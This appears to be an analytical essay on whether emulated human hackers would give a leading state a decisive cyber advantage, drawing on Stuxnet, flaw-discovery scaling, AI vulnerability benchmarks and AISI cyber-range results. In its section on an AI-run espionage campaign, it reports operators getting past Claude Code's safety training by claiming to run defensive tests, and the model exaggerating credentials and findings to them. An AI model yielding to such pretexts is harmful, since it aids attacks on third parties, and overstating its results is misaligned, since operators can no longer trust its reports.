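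Experts still disagree about what Stuxnet achieved. Aanonsen reports an estimate that it destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges. Output at Natanz fell by 15 percent in 2009, according to Abu-Nimeh, though Langner warns that the plant's problems that year could have had another cause. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years, while Slayton's brief puts the delay at less than three months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) calls the evidence circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version may even have helped Iran on balance. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to figures from the Cato Institute. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so the figures are consistent with a delay but not with a crippling blow. Even a two-year delay is less than half the time the attack took to develop.

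Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that turning code into a weapon against machinery is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. It also concludes that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, which would favour the state leading in emulation, since it would be the stronger one. Emulation would also reduce some of the complexity. Slayton found that skilled labour, including that of nuclear engineers, accounted for most of the cost of both attack and defence, and a state could copy nuclear engineers as well as hackers. To repeat Stuxnet, it would still have to obtain centrifuges, test them until they broke, and send someone to the enrichment plant at Natanz.

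### Which operations need little physical testing

Theft and espionage fit the claim best. The attacker wants information that is already on computers, can rehearse much of the break-in on copies of public software, and can check the result by reading the stolen files. Most of the remaining time goes to waiting for a way in and for safe moments to copy data. Disrupting common software fits nearly as well, because an attacker can test beforehand whether the malware disables a machine. Testing how far it will spread is much harder, as NotPetya's makers found.

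Controlled damage to unusual machinery is harder to prepare quickly. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton likewise finds that an attacker's advantages decline when the target is physical infrastructure rather than an information network. Power grids fall in between, because much of their equipment is standard but each company arranges it differently.

A rival's emulation program would contain both kinds of target. Stealing its brain models or deleting its scans would involve working on data. Secretly making its microscopes misread brain tissue would be more like Stuxnet, and the attacker would probably need a similar microscope to practise on.

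## How many more flaws a larger workforce finds

A thousand emulated hackers can search a program for a thousand times as many hours as one can, but they will find fewer than a thousand times as many flaws, because they gain nothing by finding the same flaw twice.

### If every flaw were equally hard to find

Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and a hacker finds any particular one at a rate of 1/*M* per hour, so that it takes *M* hours on average. The chance of still having missed that flaw after *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*M*). On average, then, *T* hours of searching find

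*N*(1 − e^(−*T*/*M*)) flaws.

If a program has 1,000 flaws and an *M* of 100,000 hours, ten people who each search for 2,000 hours in a year (20,000 hours in total) find about 181 flaws. A hundred people find about 865, nearly five times as many. A thousand people find all 1,000, so the extra 900 people find only 135 more. Doubling the labour almost doubles the finds while *T* is much smaller than *M*, but adds little once *T* is several times *M*, because few flaws remain.

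In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson thought large programs were near the start of this curve. He supposed that a product like Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing a year. By the formula, he finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is 1 percent. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would require Brian to have 100 million hours, but his point holds either way.) He concluded that even an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex.

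With a pool that big, adding hackers to an already huge workforce still uncovers many more bugs. If a state ran 1,000 emulated hackers around the clock at a speedup of 100, they would put in 876 million hours a year and find about 584,000 of the million bugs. Another 1,000 would find about 243,000 more, less than half as many as the first 1,000.

Anderson allowed for the fact that most bugs are useless to an attacker. If only 1 percent of them matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers to find one such bug a year, and emulation could supply them. Anderson also mentioned two ways to leave attackers fewer bugs to find. If half of the serious bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program that runs) might remove them all at once. Designers could also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely, though Anderson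 expected software companies to resist this because it makes work harder for the developers they want to attract.

### When some flaws are much harder than others

Real flaws vary enormously in how hard they are to find, which changes the result. Suppose 20 flaws take an average of 10 hours each to find, another 20 take 100 hours each, and so on, with each group ten times harder than the last. Searchers would find about 55 flaws in 1,000 hours of labour, 75 in 10,000 hours, and 115 in a million. Every tenfold increase in labour adds only about 20. But a workforce a thousand times larger would find the first 55 in one hour instead of a thousand, and a state in a hurry may care most about that speed.

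Böhme and Falk (2020) reported both effects in automated testing in *Fuzzing*. A fuzzer feeds a program many partly random inputs and watches for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. On a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, they calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding one more flaw in the same time required roughly twice as many machines.

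They gave the example of Google, which had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google stops finding new bugs, then runs the fuzzers on a hundred times as many machines for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzers would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more.

This study's favourable result for large workforces rests partly on an assumption. Böhme and Falk divided the times they had recorded instead of running 512 machines together, as if the machines could share every discovery instantly and without overhead. When they did run 32 fuzzers side by side without sharing, the extra machines helped much less. Emulated hackers would have to share their discoveries too, and explaining a half-understood program to a colleague takes longer than copying a file. The study's unfavourable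 result depends on some flaws being harder to find than others, and if all were equally hard, the simple formula would apply again.

The result is about fuzzers, though, and a hacker can also read the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that this Anthropic AI model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices. One part of the program can count past 65,535, but another can't, and that second part uses 65,535 to mean that a piece of the picture belongs to no slice. A frame with 65,536 slices therefore makes the program write outside its proper memory. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to them will almost never produce such a frame. But a hacker who reads the code and notices the two limits can work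 out what to try.

In the formula, more copies raise *T*, while a better method lowers *M*. Reading the code can lower *M* most for flaws that random testing rarely finds. Böhme and Falk similarly concluded that testers need smarter fuzzers, not just more machines. But human reviewers had also missed the FFmpeg flaw for 16 years, so some flaws are hard for readers too. Once readers have found the easy flaws, finding more may again take exponentially more work.

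The best test of this so far had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search twelve Windows components for flaws, without source code or hints about where the flaws were. Each model could inspect the compiled code and run experiments on a test machine, and it had to produce a working crash for every flaw it reported. An automated judge replayed the crashes and removed duplicates. The models could output up to 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each component.

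| Flaws found across the twelve components | First million tokens each | Second million | Third million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51 | 22 | 43 | 116 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |

Grok's new finds fell steeply, much like a fuzzer's, while GPT-6 Sol found almost twice as many flaws in the third million as in the second. Both models searched the same software, so Grok's finds dwindled while there were still at least 91 flaws that GPT-6 Sol could find. Spending doesn't explain the difference, because the two searches cost about the same, a little over $4,000 each.

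Reading more code would not have helped much either. Across all the models' searches, the number of functions (small units of code) a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found. GLM 5.3, for example, inspected 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a flaw, but it reported flaws in only 13.

Extra effort may help less in finding some kinds of flaw than others. *Business-logic* flaws are mistakes in a program's rules, as when an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice. Nothing crashes, so the searcher has to understand what the program is supposed to do. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) reports that only eight of 139 attempts succeeded when AI models got more than the usual 20 minutes and $5 per attempt on ten such tasks. Five of the eight stayed within the usual limits anyway, and seven tasks remained unsolved. GPT-6 Astra, a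 stronger model, might have done better, but it refused to take part.

### A thousand copies of one person

If a hacker looks straight at a flaw and misses it, a copy of that hacker will probably miss it too. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and one person would recognise 20 of them but never the other 80. A thousand copies of that person would find only those 20. Ten different people, each able to recognise a random 20, would find about 89. Real experts overlap more than this because they read the same papers and learn the same tricks, but the example shows why adding different people can uncover more flaws than adding hours of one person's work.

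Bug bounty programs provide some evidence about human experts. In the 35 programs covered by *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the number of flaws found rose in proportion to the number of participants raised to the power of 1.10, so a program with twice as many participants had about 2.14 times as many finds. But each person's chance of finding yet another flaw in the same program fell quickly. The study attributes this to each person's particular mix of skills and habits of mind, which exposes certain flaws but few others.

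The figures do not prove this. Programs with more flaws probably attract more people, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone thought alike. Participants also leave for newly opened programs, where money is easier to earn, so they may stop before they run out of ideas. The study still relies on this explanation to criticise Uber for using its bounty program to select a small group of hackers to hire. Uber treated hackers as substitutes for one another, when they are closer to complements. A state that emulated only its best hacker would make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

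AI models complement one another in a similar way. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software twice each on the same program. Together they found 265 security flaws. The best combination, built on GLM-5.3, found 160 of these in its two runs, or about 60 percent. Another 38 flaws were ones that only a single model found. (Any of the 24 could be that model, including a cheap one.)

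They also measured how much a second run of the same model adds, which is the closest thing to adding a copy. An average run found 68 to 91 percent of what the model's two runs found together, so the second run added 10 to 47 percent. This useful gain comes from random choices that send each run in a different direction. Emulations that start from the same saved moment might vary less, unless the state first gives them different instructions or experiences.

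Asking copies to vote does not solve the problem. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), one model judged the same code several times and the majority answer counted. Additional tries added little beyond a point somewhere between 4 and 16. If most copies share a misunderstanding, the majority answer will be wrong however many of them vote.

A simpler problem is that identical searchers keep finding the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by dividing up the code. The AI model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Many copies then each search a different file, starting with the highest rated. At the end, another copy reads each report and decides whether the flaw is real and important. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports that human teams became more effective with a similar assembly-line process, in which they searched broadly before searching deeply.

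Dividing the work keeps the copies from all finding the same bug, but it doesn't help with flaws that no copy can recognise. To find those, the state needs searchers who think differently. Shulman's idea of giving copies different lessons could help, especially if a copy had the equivalent of several years to develop its own habits. It would be quicker to scan more people or to use AI models alongside the emulations.

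### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show how much a copyable searcher can find over many runs. The company ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker on the network crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections.

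The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about forty, the average finding cost around $500, which is very cheap for code that experts have audited for decades. But a crash interrupts a rival's work without giving an attacker any access, so even the best of these finds would be of little use to a spy.

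AI used to find it harder to turn a flaw into a working exploit. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had since fixed them. In several hundred attempts to exploit these flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Because this figure counts successful attempts, it shows how reliably the model can exploit a flaw rather than how many ways into Firefox it found.

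Tests with outside researchers showed a similar jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In ExploitBench, models received 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. With the usual protections on, Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run code of its choosing, and no other model did this with even one. ExploitGym had 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with protections off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

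One of Anthropic's internal tests is closer to a search by a large workforce, because the models had to find the flaws themselves. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got beyond grade 2 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5, which means full control over what the program does next. Both models made the same number of attempts, so all of the gain came from better searching. Few flaws are worth having, since even Mythos Preview gained full control in only about one attempt in 700.

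### Better model or bigger budget?

*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview is exceptional at finding flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies use the model on their own software. The post calls the project's data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic's reason is that most of the flaws were still unpatched, which is reasonable, but withholding the details makes its totals hard to check.

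*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), which Schneier wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, argues that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity, so he was not sceptical of AI hacking in general. One of the essay's examples is a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where seven teams' AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. The organisers had planted flaws for the systems to find, which weakens the example, but Galea Curmi and Wilde note that the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

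Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a likely range of 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was unsure whether the model was also ahead at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed 142 percent more high and critical flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

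The surge supports the hacking argument more if money caused it, because then buying more labour of an existing kind was enough to find large numbers of serious flaws. If a better model caused it, the surge shows the value of better ideas, which copying a hacker does not supply. The evidence does not separate the two explanations, and both causes probably contributed. The surge has continued. *SoK* (2026), a November review of ten years of public records, reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that severe flaws that had survived for a decade or longer in widely used code were found several times more often than before.

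The best evidence against the value of more labour comes from curl, a small data-transfer tool that is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview searched it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find.

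Curl may be a better guide than OpenBSD to the world that emulated hackers would enter. By then AI systems will have searched important software for many years, and an emulated workforce will be left with the flaws they missed. The largest programs are still some way from being searched that thoroughly, however. Kim and colleagues confirmed 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one their models had searched. Companies also keep adding code, so new flaws keep appearing.

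### What runs short first

At first, the limit would be computing power. At the rough estimate of $42,000 an hour for one emulated hacker, the whole budget for the OpenBSD search would pay for less than half an hour of work. A billion dollars would buy about 24,000 hours, roughly what twelve ordinary employees work in a year. GPT-6 Sol found flaws in Windows at an average cost of $37 each, and the cheapest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found them for $11 each. At those prices, even a state with emulations would leave nearly all of the searching to AI.

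If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a billion dollars would buy the work of 12,000 employees, and the next limit would probably be a shortage of new ideas. Grok's poor results from its third million tokens are not direct evidence of this, because they show a limit of Grok, and an emulated expert might have kept finding flaws. But human bounty hunters seem to hit a similar limit when they stay with one program. If ideas did run short, fifty different experts would find more new flaws than fifty thousand copies of one expert.

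This takes away some of the appeal of copying, which was that the state would have to recruit only one expert. If it needs fifty who think differently, it faces much the same recruiting problem as an ordinary cyber command.

The supply of useful flaws depends on the target. Of GPT-6 Sol's 116 finds, the judge classed only 24 as kinds that could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. Ninety-nine of the 116 were in three components that read disk images, which an attacker can use if somebody opens a malicious file or plugs in a strange USB drive. The three components that handle network connections yielded seven. The rarest flaws are extremely expensive. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* mentions a price of $9 million for a chain of exploits that breaks into an iPhone. AISLE argues that the supply of flaws is finite but nowhere near used up. It sells AI tools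 for finding them, so it has an interest in saying so, but the Windows results are consistent with its claim.

A state needs only a few flaws that fit a laboratory's systems to break into it. In software as large as Windows, an emulated workforce would probably run out of ideas before it ran out of useful flaws. In a small program like curl, the useful flaws may run out first. More hackers would not help then, even if they thought differently, and the state would have to get in some other way, such as with a stolen password.

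## Breaking into a rival's research program

If the leading state has the security flaws and passwords it needs to start attacking a rival's emulation laboratory, what it can achieve depends on which files it targets. Some are far harder to copy or corrupt than others.

### What the laboratory holds

A laboratory working towards a human emulation would have scans of brain tissue, software that turns scans into working models, and research results, including records of what failed. Once it succeeded, it would also have the emulated people, saved as files. The leading state's rivals have by definition not got that far, so only the leading state has emulated people who could be stolen.

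In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, made from 1,400 terabytes of microscope images. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so scanning it at the same detail would produce over a billion terabytes. An emulated person would take up much less, about 1,700 terabytes (ten bytes for each of 170 trillion connections), and a research result that saves somebody a year of work may fit on one page.

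| What the laboratory holds | Rough size | What a thief gains | What a saboteur can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scans of one brain | Over a billion terabytes | Years of scanning | Spoil them at the source, with access to the microscopes |
| Model of one person | 1,700 terabytes | A trained worker, given enough computers to run it | Change connections so that the model fails |
| Emulation software | Perhaps small enough for a memory stick | Years of engineering | Add errors that look like ordinary bugs |
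| Research results | As little as a page | Knowledge of what works and what doesn't | Falsify measurements so that researchers follow a false lead |

The leading state might also just want to know how close the rival is. A few planning documents could show whether the lead is likely to last one year or ten, and they are the easiest thing to steal from the program.

### From the first machine to the data

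An intrusion has roughly five overlapping stages. The attackers take control of a first machine, extend that control to others, find the valuable data, and copy it out or alter it. They also have to stay hidden throughout.

Attackers can first get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, a stolen password, or an employee who opens a malicious file. With more labour, they can make more attempts. Suppose a laboratory has 400 employees and a well-written message has a 1 in 500 chance of fooling any one of them. If the attackers send it to all 400, there is a 55 percent chance that it fools at least one. But if 1 in 20 employees reports the message, the security team will have about 20 reports within hours. Emulated hackers could study each employee's work for the equivalent of a week and write 400 different messages, which should fool more people and prompt fewer reports.

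Today's automated attackers mostly rely on carelessness. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A laboratory that has corrected its basic mistakes would be harder to enter, but these cases provide only weak evidence of how much harder.

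The first machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the attackers next look for the credentials of people with more rights and for flaws in the software inside. In 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* still described chaining several exploits as challenging to automate. AI systems have since become much better at this. They can also build on one another's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target.

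A large workforce helps most with finding the valuable data, which is mainly reading. If the attackers have copied a million documents and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours. A thousand emulations running at 100 times human speed would finish in 50 minutes. To save money, though, the state would let AI systems do the reading and ask an emulated neuroscientist about the few hundred documents that looked important.

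Extra labour helps much less with copying data out, because the laboratory's internet connection limits how fast data can leave. It does help with altering data, because saboteurs have to work out which changes would ruin an experiment without looking suspicious. The leading state has an unusual advantage in this because it has already built an emulation, so it knows which mistakes are fatal and which took its own researchers longest to notice.

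Whether speed helps the attackers stay hidden depends on how defenders catch them. If the security team has a 1 percent chance of noticing them on any given day, shortening an intrusion from 100 days to ten cuts the chance of discovery from 63 percent to about 10 percent. But if the risk comes from each login and each search of a file server, an attacker who takes the same number of actions in a tenth of the time runs the same risk, or a higher one if the burst of activity looks odd. Emulated hackers would then do better to use their extra time to work out how to take fewer actions.

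### A campaign that AI mostly ran

The operators of a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 got past Claude Code's safety training by telling it that it worked for a cybersecurity firm and was running defensive tests, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

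Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign with nearly all of the same stages. Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped their networks, found and tested flaws, collected credentials, used them to reach further systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target, for example to approve moving from scouting a network to breaking in. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could have matched.

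Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. An emulated hacker might report its results more reliably, since an experienced person usually knows whether a password has worked.

The campaign supports the claim that a few people can direct a large amount of automated hacking. It is much weaker evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that the flaws open a rival's important systems, because an espionage service that wants secrets from someone in the chemical industry can try thirty companies and settle for the four with poor security, while a state that wants to get into one particular laboratory can't switch to an easier target. The evidence also comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders cannot check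 most of it. This is common in the field. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also relies on AI companies' own analyses for evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has better-controlled measurements, most of them about the second stage. It runs AI models on cyber ranges and measures how far they get. Its range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that the full attack would take a human expert 14 hours, and AISI has since used an estimate of 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial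 control system.

In that first study, seven models attacked both ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. Models have improved quickly since then.

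| Range | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
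| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure therefore reveals little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. The later version finished both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Kimi K3's single success matters because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,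 compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

### What a bigger budget buys

Results also improved when a model could work for longer. In the first study, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of completed steps by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. A line through those two points is

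steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(*B* / 10 million),

where *B* is the budget in tokens. Another tenfold increase would take Opus 4.6 to about 22 steps, which is what the first version of Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million tokens. On this range, the better model was therefore worth about as much as ten times the computing. If the line held all the way, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion tokens to reach the thirty-second step.

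Work by AISI and the security firm Irregular on shorter tasks found the same pattern. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Even the larger runs cost an average of about $10 each. Beyond some budget, though, the cost per success started to rise again, because a model that has made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end wastes any further tokens.

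This helps a state with a lot of cheap labour. Fuzzers looking for ever rarer flaws also had logarithmic returns, which was discouraging because the attacker wanted as many new flaws as possible. But an intruder needs to complete only one path, so a hundred times the effort is worthwhile if it turns an attack that stops halfway into one that succeeds.

### A network built to be hard

The latest range, Zero Energy, comes closest to the target in the argument. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate administrative domains for office work, management and research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a way in. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. The models' only instruction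 was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, an approach AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

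The result makes the fourth step much more plausible, since a year earlier it was reasonable to think that a well-configured network would stop automated attackers. But the models had several advantages that a real intruder would lack. A mistake in the setup let them send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold. An important Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, though a state with its own models would do the same.

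Some differences make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy is small and lacks the cloud services, employees and forgotten old machines that give real attackers more ways in. AISI also expects better supporting software or larger budgets to improve the models' results further.

Even so, Zero Energy tests only one of the five stages properly. The models started with most of the first stage already done, had no secret data to find or steal, and had nobody to hide from.

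### Adding a defender

None of AISI's three ranges has a security team that notices an intruder and reacts, and AISI did not penalise models on The Last Ones for setting off alarms. A security team could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a hacker who can complete all 32 steps every time has a 2 percent chance at each step of alerting a team that then shuts the attack down. The attack would succeed about 52 percent of the time, or about 3 percent if the chance of alerting the team were 10 percent per step.

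Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested this by putting AI defenders into cyber ranges while an AI attacker was at work. Depending on the range, the attacker achieved 41 to 100 percent of what was possible without a defender, and 0 to 55 percent with one. On a military range, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a corporate range, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45 percent.

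In one arrangement the defender had full control of every machine from the start, which few real security teams have. The team behind the study works mostly for companies that sell security AI and cyber ranges, and the study compares models from early 2026, which the Astra models have since overtaken at attacking. In its most informative result, a smaller AI model defending the corporate range spotted the intruder ten times faster than a leading model did, but it never changed the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender, so a laboratory needs to respond effectively to intruders as well as detect them quickly.

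The consulting firm Booz Allen also had 18 American and Chinese models attack a defended network without supporting software. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. So defences stop many automated attackers, but they seem to stop the best ones less and less often. Nobody has yet published a test of the Astra models against a skilled security team on a network like Zero Energy.

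### Security built to withstand a state

The best guide to how well a laboratory could protect itself is work on a similar problem, protecting an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of such an attacker, at most |
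|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations of the most capable states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

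An emulation laboratory would need security level 5. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this level as suitable for an organisation that is the priority target of a state's hackers. RAND did not think an AI company could reach that level soon without help from its government.

RAND defines its levels of attacker partly by labour, so emulation would blur the distinctions between them. A thousand specialists working for three years put in about six million hours. A thousand emulations at a speedup of 100 would do that much thinking in two and a half days. This would cost about $250 billion at the rough estimate of $42,000 per hour of emulated thinking. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, it would cost $250 million, well within the budget RAND assigns to level 5 attackers. A state could then mount a top-priority effort against every laboratory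 that interested it, whereas today it has to choose among them.

Besides labour, however, RAND's level 5 attacker has access to other organisations, built up over decades, as well as agents in the right places and the ability to intercept communications. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a co-author's summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights. Bribing an employee or tampering with hardware on its way to the laboratory takes an emulated planner about as long as it takes anyone else.

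A laboratory at level 5 would keep its most important files on a network with no outside connection. Malware can still get into such a network if someone carries it in, as happened with Stuxnet. Theft is harder than sabotage, because stolen data has to come back out, while sabotage software can act on its own. But a saboteur who can't communicate with the software can't tell whether the plan has worked or correct it if it hasn't. Isolation also slows the laboratory down, since its researchers can't easily share data with colleagues or use outside computers. A rival desperate to catch up may therefore decide not to isolate its files.

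Limits on outgoing data are less of a nuisance, and they would protect an emulated person very well, much better than they would protect an AI model. If an attacker can hide 20 gigabytes a night in ordinary traffic, copying the emulation's 1,700 terabytes would take 233 years. Even if the thief could compress the file a hundredfold without destroying what made the person useful, the copying would take more than two years. An AI model that fits on 16 of the same chips would take about two months. A thief who no longer cared about hiding could fill a line of 10 gigabits a second and copy the whole emulation in 16 days, but the laboratory could stop the theft by noticing the traffic and unplugging the line.

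Ideas are the hardest thing to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI, notes that research insights are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone can reveal an insight in a brief conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen. The same would be true of emulation research. A laboratory that caps outgoing traffic at a few megabytes a day can still lose a three-paragraph explanation of how to estimate a connection's strength from a scan.

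Insiders make this worse, since they can memorise the paragraphs and need no hacking. Emulated hackers could help an intelligence service choose whom to approach by reading thousands of stolen emails for signs of debt or resentment. Winning that person's trust would still take months of ordinary meetings.

### Stealing from behind, sabotaging from ahead

A state that already has working emulations has little to gain by stealing from a rival, far less than a laggard would. It might find a clever method that its own researchers missed, or learn how soon the rival will catch up. But it would gain mainly by delaying the rival, and to do that it has to sabotage the rival's work.

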